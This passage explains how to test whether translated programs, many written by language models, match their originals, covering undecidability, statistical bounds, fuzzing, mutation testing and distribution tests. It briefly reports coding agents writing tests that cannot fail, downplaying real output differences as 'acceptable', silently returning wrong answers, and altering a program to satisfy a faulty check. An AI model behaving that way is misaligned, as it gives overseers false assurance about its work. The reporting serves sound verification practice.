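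Karten and colleagues use policy transfers to test equivalence for an intended use, in this case whether the remaining differences between two simulators affect training. Equal scores are good evidence for someone who wants to train similar policies, but much weaker evidence for someone who wants to use PokeJAX as the referee in a tournament. Even a translation that is equivalent in the strictest meaning may not suit its intended use, because it could return the right output every time and still be too slow.

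### Why no procedure can decide every case

It would be convenient to have a program that reads any two programs and reports whether they are equivalent in the strict sense. No such program can exist. To see why, suppose that someone had written one and called it SAME. Choose any program A and any input a for it, and write two small programs:

- P takes a number, ignores it, runs A on a, and then returns 0.
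- Q takes a number and returns 0.

If A eventually stops on a, P returns 0 for every number, as Q does, so the two are equivalent. If A runs forever, P never returns anything, so they are not equivalent. We could therefore use SAME's answer on P and Q to determine whether A stops on a. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, known as the *halting problem*, for every A and every a, so SAME can't exist.

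Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs give the same results as a given reference implementation and others don't, so equivalence is undecidable even when the reference is chosen in advance.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove that particular pairs are equivalent. Many translated programs always halt, including simulators with a fixed episode length. The obstacle to comparing two such simulators exhaustively is the number of inputs, not the halting problem. A game with three possible actions has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences of 100 actions. Karten and colleagues call an exhaustive comparison intractable and rely on 100 episodes instead.

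Tests can disprove equivalence, because a single input that produces different outputs is enough. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) tested language models' refactorings, which are rewrites meant to preserve what the code does. Generated inputs exposed differences in 19–22% of the rewrites by Qwen-2.5, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o, which are all well behind today's best models. The true shares may be higher, since other rewrites could differ on untested inputs.

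Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent doesn't get around Rice's theorem, and it is hard to know how far to trust the answer. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks created non-equivalent pairs through controlled changes to code, so a model could score well just by judging how similar two programs look. Similar appearance is a poor guide to equivalence in translated code, as the wrapped index showed.

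### When a finite number of tests is enough

If a function has few possible inputs, a test can try them all. The Game Boy's processor adds numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs. A computer can check them all in well under a second, and if the two versions of addition agree on every pair, they are proven equivalent, as long as the result depends on nothing else.

Testing every input is practical for some numerical code. A function of one float32 number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a complete check takes about 72 minutes at a million comparisons a second. For a function of two float32 numbers, it would take more than 580,000 years.

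Finitely many tests can also be enough when the number of inputs is infinite, if the tester knows something about the form of both programs. Polynomials are the classic example. Suppose the reference computes x³ + 2x and a bad translation computes 3x²:

| x | Reference: x³ + 2x | Translation: 3x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 33 | 27 |

Three tests pass and the fourth fails because the difference between the two formulas, x³ − 3x² + 2x, factors into x(x − 1)(x − 2), which is zero only at 0, 1 and 2. In general, a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros unless it is zero everywhere. If two polynomials of degree 3 or less agree at any four points, their difference has too many zeros for its degree, so it must be zero everywhere and the two programs agree on every number.

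The polynomial's degree has to come from reading the code, because the tests can't establish it. The degree is easy to find when the code only adds and multiplies, but a single `if` can invalidate the argument. A translation that computes x³ + 2x everywhere except at x = 1,000 passes all four tests and is still wrong. Rounding and integer overflow cause a similar problem, because the program then no longer computes an exact polynomial.

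The number of test points grows quickly with the number of variables. Lipton (2009) explains in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* that a fixed list of tests may need as many as (d + 1)ᵏ points for a polynomial of degree d in k variables. For degree 3 and ten variables, that is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Random points are far more efficient. If the tester picks each variable at random from s values, two different polynomials of degree d agree at the chosen point with probability at most d/s. With d = 3 and s = 3,000, a wrong translation has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing one test, and at most a 1 in a million chance of passing two independent tests. Lipton and Richard DeMillo published a slightly weaker version of this bound in 1978 for use in program testing.

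### What n passing tests guarantee

Most translated programs are not polynomials, and for them random testing gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the translation disagrees with the reference on a fraction p of the inputs that the generator draws. Each test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

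(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate is above the bound, the chance of a clean run is less than 5%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figures for safety-critical programs and replaces the 3 with 4.6 for 99% confidence.

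QuickCheck runs 100 tests by default, and Karten and colleagues require 100 rollouts. A translation that goes wrong in 1% of battles has a 37% chance of passing a 100-battle test, and a policy then trained on it for a million battles will play about 10,000 faulty ones.

A larger test with some failures can even give a tighter bound than a small clean one. Yu's Pokémon engine first disagreed with Showdown on 6 of 500 random opening turns. Six failures in 500 independent tests give a 95% upper bound of about 2.4%, below the 2.95% from a clean run of 100. (This doesn't make Yu's engine the more faithful one, because Yu tested single turns and Karten and colleagues tested whole battles.)

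In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) found this kind of calculation unsatisfying because the required number of tests seemed much too low and doesn't depend on the size of the program or its input domain. The calculation gives the same 2.95% for the 318 lines of Pong in JAX and the 55,629 lines of PokeJAX.

The arithmetic is right because the bound limits how often the program fails, not how many faults it contains. But Hamlet's worry is reasonable for a program with many special cases, where good behaviour in one case is no evidence about another. PokeJAX has 1,370 separate functions for move effects. If one of them is broken and its move comes up in one battle out of 500, there is an 82% chance that 100 battles will never use it. The bound still holds, since 0.2% is less than 2.95%, but the move is wrong every time someone plays it. The obvious remedy is to test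 each move separately.

### The conditions behind the bound

**The draws must be independent.** For a simulator, one draw is a whole episode, because what happens at step 500 depends on step 499. Counting 100 episodes of 1,000 steps as 100,000 tests would give an unjustified bound of 0.003%. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything that enters a program between one reset and the next as a single input. The reset must also be complete. Even a reboot doesn't return Linux to a known state, because Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of randomness.

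Hand-written tests aren't random samples of inputs, so dividing 3 by the 52,898 conformance tests that Ladybird's port passed doesn't give a valid bound on its failure rate. QuickCheck's inputs are random, but they get larger during the run, so the bound applies to the average failure rate over the sizes it tried. A fault that appears only in large inputs has little effect on that average.

The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in real use, including those that nobody thinks of as inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. For a translation, the hidden input might be the time zone or the model of graphics processor, and a suite that always runs on the same machine will never vary it.

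A passing suite establishes equivalence only if its tests detect every failure. For example, if a translated simulator corrupts a variable that hasn't yet affected any compared output, the episode still passes.

**The code must be final before the test begins.** Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, note that testing measures the final version only if the tester does not correct it after the last failure. If someone repairs the code and reruns the same inputs, the bound no longer applies.

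### How far more testing can go

Even when all the conditions hold, the time testing takes limits what a passing suite can establish. Butler and Finelli consider a life-critical system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly calls the levels of reliability that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

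Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but run quickly in tests. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. They expect few real-time systems to qualify, partly because someone also has to check each answer, which can take longer than running the program.

Translated simulators are in a better position because the reference program supplies the answers automatically, although the comparison can run no faster than the slower program. Showdown ran at 21,000 steps a second with random actions on one processor. At 100 steps a battle, it could play 3 million battles in about four hours, not counting the time to compare outputs. Through the slower network interface that researchers normally use, at 681 steps a second, the same battles would take five days. Karten and colleagues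 could probably have run enough battles for a bound of one in a million, so the 100 episodes look more like a choice than a practical limit. A bound of one in a billion would take 1,000 times as long, which is more than five months even at the faster speed.

### How the generator changes the claim

All these bounds apply only to the inputs the generator draws. If it never draws a negative index, the faulty C function for wrapping an index passes 3 million tests, and the tester can correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. But a game that uses the function to step left from cell 0 gets the wrong cell every time.

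If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the failure rate in testing, because each failing input adds at most c times as much to the total. For example, if a certain kind of battle makes up one in 10,000 generated battles but one in 10 real ones, c is at least 1,000, and a failure rate bound of one in a million for generated battles guarantees no better than one in 1,000 for real ones. If real players produce a kind of battle that the generator never does, no value of c is large enough, and running more tests from the same generator won't help.

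Ladkin and Littlewood point out that some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The records of past operation contain no example of this because the developer didn't consider it relevant. If a customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail, even though the customer's inputs match the records in every other way. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that the distributions of recorded inputs and customer inputs be identical and "not merely similar".

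That standard is hard to meet, and drawing all possible inputs with equal probability usually falls far short. Hamlet gives the examples of a radar signal and a payroll file, which have so much internal structure that random data almost never resembles them. A program could therefore pass any number of random tests without receiving one realistic input. Hamlet suggests using live radar signals and old payroll files instead. For a Pokémon engine, the equivalent is recorded battles between people, like the 527 that Yu replayed. They are closer to real play than random moves, though they can't show what players will try in the future.

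### Agreement is not correctness

A differential test can limit how often the translation disagrees with the reference, which is different from how often the translation is wrong. Suppose the reference is wrong on a fraction a of inputs, and the two programs disagree on a fraction b. Whenever the translation is wrong, either the reference gives the same wrong answer or the two disagree, so the translation is wrong on at most a + b of inputs and, by similar reasoning, on at least a − b. When b is tiny, the translation is wrong almost exactly as often as the reference. Testing against the reference can reduce b but not a. If the translation corrects one of the reference's mistakes, it fails the test on that input.

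Karten and colleagues built TCGJax's Python reference themselves from rules on official websites, so *a* is the main uncertainty there. A policy trained in the JAX version won 58% of its games in that version and 56% in the Python version. Those scores bear only on *b*, because the policy never played the real *Pokémon TCG Pocket*. Of the checks they describe, only the one against the published rules bears directly on *a*.

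Another way to look for errors would be to have someone else write a second version from the rules and compare the two. This would be useful, but agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seems. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two such versions would both fail on about one input in 2 million, but versions failed together much more often than independence predicts.

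Two versions of a card game written from the same web page could easily share mistakes, particularly where the page is vague. If AI agents write both, they may also misread the page in the same way. A translation is even less independent, since the translator works from the reference's code. To find out whether TCGJax follows the real game's rules, someone would have to record matches in the official app, replay them in the Python version and see where the two differ.

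## Which wrong translations pass, and how can a suite's blind spots be measured?

In July 2026, Ludwig and Anklesaria published a study of 16 scientific programs from seven fields, including physics, computer vision and the simulation of neurons. Language models had translated the programs' *kernels*, the functions that do the heavy computation, from CUDA to OpenMP. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors, and OpenMP is a standard for parallel code that runs on many kinds of hardware. They used a tool called Kaizen to look for faults that the developers' own tests miss.

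### A missing line

One of the programs simulates neurons. Each neuron builds up voltage until it fires, and then it can't fire again for a short *refractory period*. The program counts down this period for each neuron by running `ref_time -= dt` at every time step, where `dt` is 0.1.

Before the translation, Kaizen had inserted two unused variables just above the countdown line, which did not change the program's behavior. The translator removed the variables, but it also removed the countdown line. The new version compiled and ran, but its countdown no longer decreased.

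The program takes three numbers as input: neurons per group, groups, and time steps. The faulty translation passed on all three sets of inputs the developers supplied, but Kaizen's generated inputs exposed the fault.

| Input | Source | Neurons | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100, 10) | Developers | 10,000 | 10 | Pass |
| (1000, 100, 10) | Developers | 100,000 | 10 | Pass |
| (500, 1000, 50) | Developers | 500,000 | 50 | Pass |
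| (10, 128, 1) | Kaizen | 1,280 | 1 | Fail |
| (2048, 200, 200) | Kaizen | 409,600 | 200 | Fail |

A 50-step run with 500,000 neurons didn't reveal the fault, but a single step with 1,280 neurons did, and the reason isn't obvious. It is partly that the program outputs each neuron's spike value only for the last step, so two versions can differ in earlier steps and still agree at the end. The random starting states also depend on the size of the arrays, and the countdown matters only for some of those states. Ludwig and Anklesaria add that the simulation has to run long enough for differences to build up, but one of the failures came after a single step, so a long run isn't always necessary.

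The fault was also hard to detect. At the first neuron where the two versions disagreed, one gave 0.000 and the other 0.001, and the program's tolerance is 0.001. A slightly looser tolerance could have hidden the disagreement there.

### Six kinds of error that compile

Ludwig and Anklesaria sort the errors that survived compilation into six classes. The developers' inputs exposed none of them.

| Class of error | What the translation does | Example |
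|---|---|---|
| Eliminated intermediate variable | Uses a raw input where the original used a value calculated from it | A program for interpolating map data skips a normalisation, so every later comparison is on the wrong scale |
| Transferred execution assumption | Relies on a guarantee that CUDA gives and OpenMP doesn't | OpenMP starts fewer threads than the code expects, and the program skips some outputs |
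| Wrong loop bound | Loops up to the size of a thread block instead of the size of the data | The program fills 128 of 768 columns |
| Missing statement | Leaves out a necessary update | The neuron's countdown |
| Wrong scope for shared memory | Declares shared variables where threads may not see one another's changes | One thread adds up totals that may lack the other threads' work |
| Flattened index | Uses the same number for a tile's row and its column | The program fills only the diagonal of a grid |

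Kaizen chose its inputs by combining extreme values, random draws, small changes to earlier inputs, and inputs aimed at code that had not yet run. The table suggests more specifically that a generator for this kind of code should draw sizes both above and below the block size, and grids several tiles wide and high. A test with 100 columns can't detect a loop that stops at 128, and a test on a single-tile grid can't detect the flattened index because that tile's row and column are both 0.

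A model's translations of a given program were often either all correct or all incorrect. One model's translations of a program for vector cross products all compiled, and all 61 that went through the full comparison were correct. The same model's 393 translations of the neuron program, each from a slightly different version of the source, also compiled, but none was correct on every input.

That zero may overstate the translator's failure. Kaizen's inputs also exposed faults in the original CUDA code for the neuron program and two others. The paper counts a translation as correct only if it matches the original on every input, so a translation that gave the right answer where the original failed would count as wrong.

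The translators were also small models, with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, which their developers had fine-tuned to translate kernels. On whole programs, the best of them got 7 out of 47 right. Today's coding agents are far more capable, so the study's error rates are a poor guide to theirs. The classes of error should stay relevant for longer, because several come from differences between CUDA and OpenMP that any translator has to handle, and another, dropped lines, also occurs when people rewrite code.

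### How often do existing tests miss a difference?

The clearest count of faulty rewrites that pass their tests comes from refactoring, a task related to translation in which the code stays in the same language. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* compared 3,538 rewritten Python programs with their originals, using 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs for each. The outputs differed for 933 of the rewrites (26%), and 202 of those 933 (about 22%) had passed every test that came with the original program.

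A team deciding whether to accept a rewrite needs a different figure, the chance that a passing rewrite is wrong. If the 2,605 rewrites with no detected difference all passed the existing tests, 2,807 rewrites passed in total, and 202 (7%) were wrong. This figure depends on the translator as well as the tests. With the same tests and a translator that changes the behaviour of only 2% of programs, about 0.4% of passing rewrites would be wrong. That is probably optimistic, because a better translator's remaining errors are likely to be subtler, and the tests would miss a larger share of them.

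Having more tests made surprisingly little difference. The programs came from three collections averaging 3, 8 and 21 tests per program, and the tests missed 21.7%, 20.7% and 22.4% of the faulty rewrites respectively. The collection with the most tests also has the most complex programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tests. Still, the result fits the paper's suggestion that many of the extra tests exercise the same paths through the code.

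For translation itself, the evidence comes from cases where two methods of checking disagreed. Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (*MATCHFIXAGENT*, 2026) collected 2,219 pairs of original and translated functions from earlier projects, along with the verdicts of those projects' checking systems. They then had AI agents judge the same pairs by analysing the code and writing new tests. Two of the researchers investigated by hand 145 cases where the verdicts conflicted, and found that the existing systems were wrong in 88 and the agents in 57.

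The existing systems accepted some wrong translations and rejected some good ones. Some of the rejections happened because a system garbled values while passing them from one language to the other. Inadequate unit tests were the most common cause of error, accounting for 42 of the 88 wrong verdicts.

In one of these cases, a Go function counted the characters in a string, and its Rust translation used `.len()`, which counts bytes. The two counts match for ASCII text (unaccented letters, digits and basic symbols), where each character takes one byte. A smiling emoji is one character but four bytes, so the translation returns 4 where the original returns 1. The project's tests contained only ASCII text, and the checking system marked the two functions as equivalent.

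The agents were no substitute for good tests, though. Ibrahimzada and colleagues attribute 30 of the agents' 57 errors to hallucination. The study mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is well behind current models. The researchers also sampled 110 verdicts and found 4 where the agents and the existing systems agreed but were both wrong. In one of the four, the Go code treated an unknown word as zero and continued, while the Rust code returned an error. Neither check had tested the functions well enough to expose the difference.

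### Faults that appeared only in real use

Benchmarks like these consist mostly of small functions, whereas OpenAI's July 2026 field report covers eight projects on working scientific software, three of which included rewrites in Rust. The people who ran the projects wrote the accounts afterward. OpenAI checked the accounts for consistency but did not reproduce every result, and it calls the projects a selected view of current practice rather than a representative sample. OpenAI also sells coding agents, and its own staff ran some of the projects. The report is therefore weak evidence about how often such rewrites succeed. Its descriptions of what went wrong are more convincing, since the contributors had little reason to invent failures in their own software.

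The contributors set very different standards for a match. A program that simulates DNA sequencing had to produce the same bytes as before. MHCflurry, which predicts targets for immune cells, had to reproduce its old predictions within small tolerances, and bayesm, a statistics package, had to reproduce certain averages.

The most instructive project is rustar-aligner, a Rust replacement for the program STAR. STAR takes short RNA sequences, known as *reads*, and works out where in a genome each one came from. Many laboratories depend on STAR, but its active development seems to have stopped. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute and colleagues had coding agents write the replacement, which had to reproduce the behaviour of more than 20,000 lines of C and C++.

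To test it, they ran both programs on 10,000 reads from yeast and compared five fields of the output for each read:

- its position in the genome
- how its letters line up with the genome there
- the program's confidence in the position
- the number of places where the read fits
- whether the two halves of a paired read fit together properly

STAR sometimes picks at random between equally good positions. After the developers allowed for these ties, the programs agreed on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired reads.

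The developers then tried rustar-aligner inside nf-core/rnaseq, a widely used *pipeline* (a chain of programs in which each works on the previous one's output), and found more faults. When counting the reads it couldn't place, rustar-aligner put some in the wrong category. It left out information about paired reads, which worsened a later program's estimates of gene activity. It also added 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the average quality the pipeline reported.

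A quality score of Q means that the estimated chance that the sequencing machine misread a letter is 10^(−Q/10), so 33 means about 1 in 2,000 and 66 means about 1 in 4 million. The 33 probably came from the usual text format for reads, which stores each score as a character whose code is 33 higher than the score. BAM, the binary format for aligned reads, stores the score itself.

The comparison on yeast reads could not have caught this error even with a billion reads, because quality wasn't one of the five fields compared. The neuron program's developers had tried the wrong inputs, but here the inputs were fine and the test didn't check the output that was wrong. The 99.8% figure was accurate for those five fields but didn't measure the rest of the file.

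If the paired-read disagreement rate of 0.117% in those five fields also held for a human dataset of 186 million reads, about 218,000 reads would differ. The rate might not hold, because the human genome is much larger than yeast's and far more repetitive.

The amount of test data matters too. Philip Ewels of the software company Seqera used agents to combine 15 quality-control tools from the same pipeline into one program, RustQC. The agents had a first version within days, but matching the original output took another month. Ewels ran the pipeline once with the old tools and once with RustQC, and compared the values, column headings and file names. He used public data from several organisms and found that many edge cases appeared only at realistic scale, though his account doesn't list them.

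An odd kind of read that turns up once in a million has a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 reads, while a dataset of 186 million reads contains about 186 of them. Real data also has error patterns that are hard to imitate with artificial reads.

The failures Ewels describes were mostly small differences in numbers or formatting, and almost never crashes. The agent tended to dismiss these differences as "scientifically valid" or "acceptable", so he left every decision about correctness to the comparison with the original tools. He also had to push the agent to make unsupported features fail with an error, because it tended to return a wrong answer silently.

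### What line coverage leaves out

People found these faults when they eventually tried better inputs or checked more of the output. It would be useful to know where a suite is weak before then. The most common measure is *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests.

Low coverage shows that a suite has blind spots, because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs. In one of the Java projects that Ibrahimzada and colleagues studied, a file-upload library, the existing tests reached only 21% of the sampled functions. The checking system couldn't give a verdict on 172 of the library's 192 translated functions.

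High coverage is much less informative, because it shows only that a line ran, not that a test checked the result. If the function for counting characters is a single line, a test on the word "cat" gives 100% coverage, and the answer is 3 in both languages. A test could even run the whole program without comparing any results.

Coverage of the translated code can't reveal a line that the translator dropped, so the faulty neuron program could have perfect coverage. Measuring coverage on the original as well is a sensible precaution, because it shows which behaviour the tests have never exercised. It wouldn't have helped with the neuron program, though, because all three of the developers' inputs ran the original's countdown line, which executes at every time step.

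### Planting faults on purpose

Adding faults to a program on purpose is a more direct way to check whether a suite detects them. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small fault, and runs the suite on every copy. The suite *kills* a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original.

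Take a simplified neuron with a voltage v and a countdown w, both whole numbers. At each step, the program does two things:

- It sets w to max(w − 1, 0).
- The neuron fires if v ≥ 10 and w = 0.

Suppose the suite has three tests. With v = 12 and w = 0, the neuron should fire. With v = 5 and w = 0, it shouldn't, because the voltage is too low. With v = 12 and w = 3, it shouldn't, because it is still waiting. Each test runs both lines, so line coverage is 100%.

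| Mutant | Do the three tests kill it? | An input that kills it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the countdown line | No | v = 12, w = 1 |
| Change v ≥ 10 to v > 10 | No | v = 10, w = 0 |
| Change w − 1 to w − 2 | No | v = 12, w = 2 |
| Change "and" to "or" | Yes | v = 5, w = 0 |
| Change w = 0 to w ≤ 0 | No | None |

The last mutant behaves exactly like the original, because w is never negative after the first line, so it doesn't count. The suite killed one of the other four mutants and scores 25%. The first mutant has the same fault as Kaizen's neuron program, and the three tests miss it even though they look reasonable and cover every line. Adding the three inputs listed for the surviving mutants would raise the score to 100%.

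The survivors are more useful than the score, since each one points to a missing test. They can also reveal a weak generator. Suppose a differential test draws integers uniformly, v from 0 to 20 and w from 0 to 5. The missing countdown changes the result for 11 of the 126 possible inputs, and 100 random tests will almost certainly include one of them. Changing ≥ to > changes the result for only 2 inputs, and 100 tests miss both about 20% of the time. If v were a decimal number, a random draw would almost never be exactly 10, so the generator would have to include that value deliberately.

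According to OpenAI's report, the agents working on rustar-aligner made this kind of mistake, writing >= in places where STAR has >. The error affected only some reads and was nearly invisible in the output. To find faults like this, the developers added debugging output to both programs and followed single reads through them until the two diverged.

Mutants can expose gaps in the comparison as well as in the inputs. If someone had planted a fault in rustar-aligner that added 1 to every quality score, the comparison of five fields would still have shown 99.8% agreement, and the mutant's survival would have revealed that nobody was checking the quality scores.

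Mutants can also expose tests that cannot fail. While Ferguson was building svb, a data compression library, the agent wrote tests that passed and looked plausible but weren't valid. He caught them by reading the code at each iteration. A suite of such tests would kill few or no mutants, which would warn a team without anyone having to read every test.

The opposite problem is a test that fails when the program is right. The same report describes HelixForge, a project that inserts known mutations into genetic data. A faulty check there reported a problem that didn't exist, and the agents responded by changing the program. Mutation testing won't reveal this, because a test that always fails appears to kill every mutant. The usual safeguard is to run the suite on the unaltered program first. For a translation, that could mean comparing the reference with itself, which should pass.

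Mutation testing is slow. A suite that takes one minute needs about 17 hours to test 1,000 mutants one at a time. Someone also has to decide which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original, and by Rice's theorem no tool can settle every case. Most importantly, a high score shows only that the suite catches the kinds of fault the tool planted. Standard tools make small edits, such as swapping one operator for another. They don't usually replace a count of characters with a count of bytes, or give a tile's row and column the same number.

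A team checking a translation should therefore add mutants that imitate translation errors. Kaizen's six classes are a good starting point for GPU code. For a translation from Python to C, one mutant should round the quotient of a negative number the wrong way, as in the wrapped-index example. Each output field should also have at least one mutant that changes only that field.

Such checks are needed more when a language model writes the properties. Bose (2025), in *From Prompts to Properties*, asked two small models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, to list the properties that a correct solution to a programming problem should have. By Bose's manual count, they missed 9–13% of the necessary properties. Newer models would presumably do better, but a suite still can't reject a translation for breaking a rule that nobody wrote down. A mutant that breaks the rule and survives shows that the rule is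 missing from the suite.

Bose also concludes that unit tests make generated code look better than property-based tests do, but the evidence for this is mixed. On one set of problems, 52% of StarCoder's solutions passed all the property-based tests. Bose compares this with 59% for unit tests, but that is the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes. The chance that a single attempt passes the unit tests was 49%, slightly below the property-based rate. For CodeLlama, the single-attempt rate was 54% on unit tests, compared with 48% on property-based tests.

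### Testing the translator

All these methods examine one translation at a time. Another approach is to test the translator by giving it many programs and checking whether its translations have the properties they should. Eniser, Wüstholz and Christakis did this with a tool called NOMOS in *Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models* (2024). They wrote 38 properties and found thousands of violations in four translation models, all now several years old.

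Some of the properties concern a single translation. For example, if the original program compiles, the translation should too. That isn't always a fair requirement, because the original may call a library function that has no counterpart in the new language. Eniser and colleagues therefore also wrote properties that compare two translations. For one of these, NOMOS renames one parameter in a copy of a program and has the model translate both versions. If only one translation compiles, the name change must have caused the difference, because both versions call the same library functions.

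The value of properties like this depends on the assumptions behind them. One of NOMOS's properties requires the translation to have as many conditional statements as the original. That may be reasonable for a literal translation from Java to C++, but a good translation into JAX could violate it on almost every function, because code for graphics processors often replaces conditionals with arithmetic on whole arrays.

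Kaizen extends this idea with 15 kinds of change that preserve a program's behaviour. They include renaming variables, adding code that never runs, reordering independent declarations and inserting comments that contradict the code. One purpose is to make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a published benchmark. The changes also show how much a translation depends on irrelevant details of the source.

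For some programs, whether a model translated the code correctly depended heavily on which of several equivalent versions it was given. Kaizen made 92 equivalent versions of a program that interpolates map data. One model translated 43 of them correctly, and another translated all 92 correctly. A team that gave the first model only one version would have had a roughly even chance of getting a correct translation, and could not have predicted the result from the source.

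Translating altered versions of a program gives an estimate of how often the translator makes mistakes on that program. As the refactoring figures showed, a team needs this estimate to judge how likely a passing translation is to be wrong. A failure on an altered version doesn't prove that the translation of the original is wrong. For instance, the translator dropped the neuron's countdown line from a version with added variables, but it might have kept the line when translating the untouched source.

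Variants can also help find faults in a particular translation. If a team translates several variants of a program and two of the translations disagree on some input, at least one is wrong, and that input is worth adding to the suite. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the translations can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did. For one image-processing program, Kaizen tested two models on 252 variants each, and neither model produced a correct translation.

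## Why can sample size decide whether a statistical test passes?

One of Pong's six small tests compares statistical distributions, and both Gemini's and Claude's translations fail it. Karten and colleagues call the test "sensitive to sample size", but they don't say what quantity it measures, how many samples it draws or by how much the translations failed.

The two models may have made the same mistake, so the test isn't necessarily at fault. Both worked from the same 225 lines of C and the same prompts, and both could, for example, have given the ball a slightly wrong range of starting speeds.

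Running the original program twice with different seeds, and testing the second run as if it came from a translation, is a quick way to check the test itself. A sound test at the usual 5% level should fail on about five of 100 such pairs. If it fails on more than ten, the test is almost certainly faulty, because a sound test would do so only about 1% of the time. If the pairs of original runs fail at about the expected 5% rate but the translations keep failing, the translations probably do differ from the original.

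### Sharing the random numbers

A team needs a statistical test only if it can't make both programs use the same random numbers. It can do this, for example, by recording every number the reference draws and having the translation read the recording instead of calling its own generator. Suppose a dice simulator turns a random number between 0 and 1 into a roll by multiplying by 6, rounding down and adding 1. If the recorded number is 0.42, both programs must roll a 3, so a single roll can expose a bug.

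Karten and colleagues presumably did something similar for Pong's exact rollouts, because C and JAX turn the same seed into different random numbers. That may also be why the suite includes a distribution test. Replaying recorded values bypasses the translation's own random-number code, so a fault in that code stays hidden until someone compares distributions. The rollout comparison checks the formula for the starting speed only if the two programs share the raw numbers between 0 and 1 that go into it, rather than the finished speed.

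Sharing one stream of random numbers works only if both programs draw from it in the same order, which was the difficulty for pkmn's Pokémon engine. A team can avoid this problem by labeling each random number, for example "critical hit, turn 12", so that both programs can look up the same number in any order. Labels still fail when the translation uses a different method to produce the same distribution. For example, it might roll a die by drawing a whole number from 1 to 8 and drawing again if it gets 7 or 8. The die is still fair, but if the original program uses another method, the two use up random numbers differently, and the team has to compare many rolls from each.

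### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare two sets of outputs. For any value x, each sample has some share of its outputs at or below x. The test statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two shares at any x. If the reference gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the translation gives 3, 4, 5 and 6, D is 0.5, a difference reached at x = 2, where half of the reference's outputs and none of the translation's are at or below x.

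Two samples from the same program also differ by chance, so the test fails only when D is above a threshold. For samples of sizes n and m, the threshold at the 5% level is approximately

1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With 100 outputs from each program, the threshold is 0.19. With a million from each, it is 0.0019.

Suppose the original Pong draws the ball's speed evenly between 0 and 1, and the translation draws it evenly between 0 and 1.0101. All of the original's speeds are at or below 1, but only 99% of the translation's are, so the true gap is 0.01. That gap is far too small for the test to detect with 100 samples a side, but it is five times the threshold with a million.

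The table shows approximately how often this test fails. The last column is for a cruder test, run on a correct dice simulator, that fails if the two programs' average rolls differ by more than 0.05.

| Samples from each program | Threshold for D | Failures, correct translation | Failures, true gap of 0.01 | Failures of the dice test, correct translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 4% | 4% | 84% |
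| 10,000 | 0.019 | 5% | 17% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 5% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

A test can therefore be sensitive to sample size in two opposite ways. A test with a fixed limit, like the one on dice averages, can fail a correct translation because it has too few samples, and drawing more fixes this. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a correct translation fails about 5% of the time regardless of sample size. If its failures become more common as the sample grows, the two distributions differ, though perhaps by too little to matter.

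So Karten and colleagues' explanation doesn't rule out a fault in the Pong translations. That would require rerunning the test with more samples and measuring the gap. Reducing the sample until the test passes would prove nothing, because even the faulty speed range passes 96% of the time with 100 samples.

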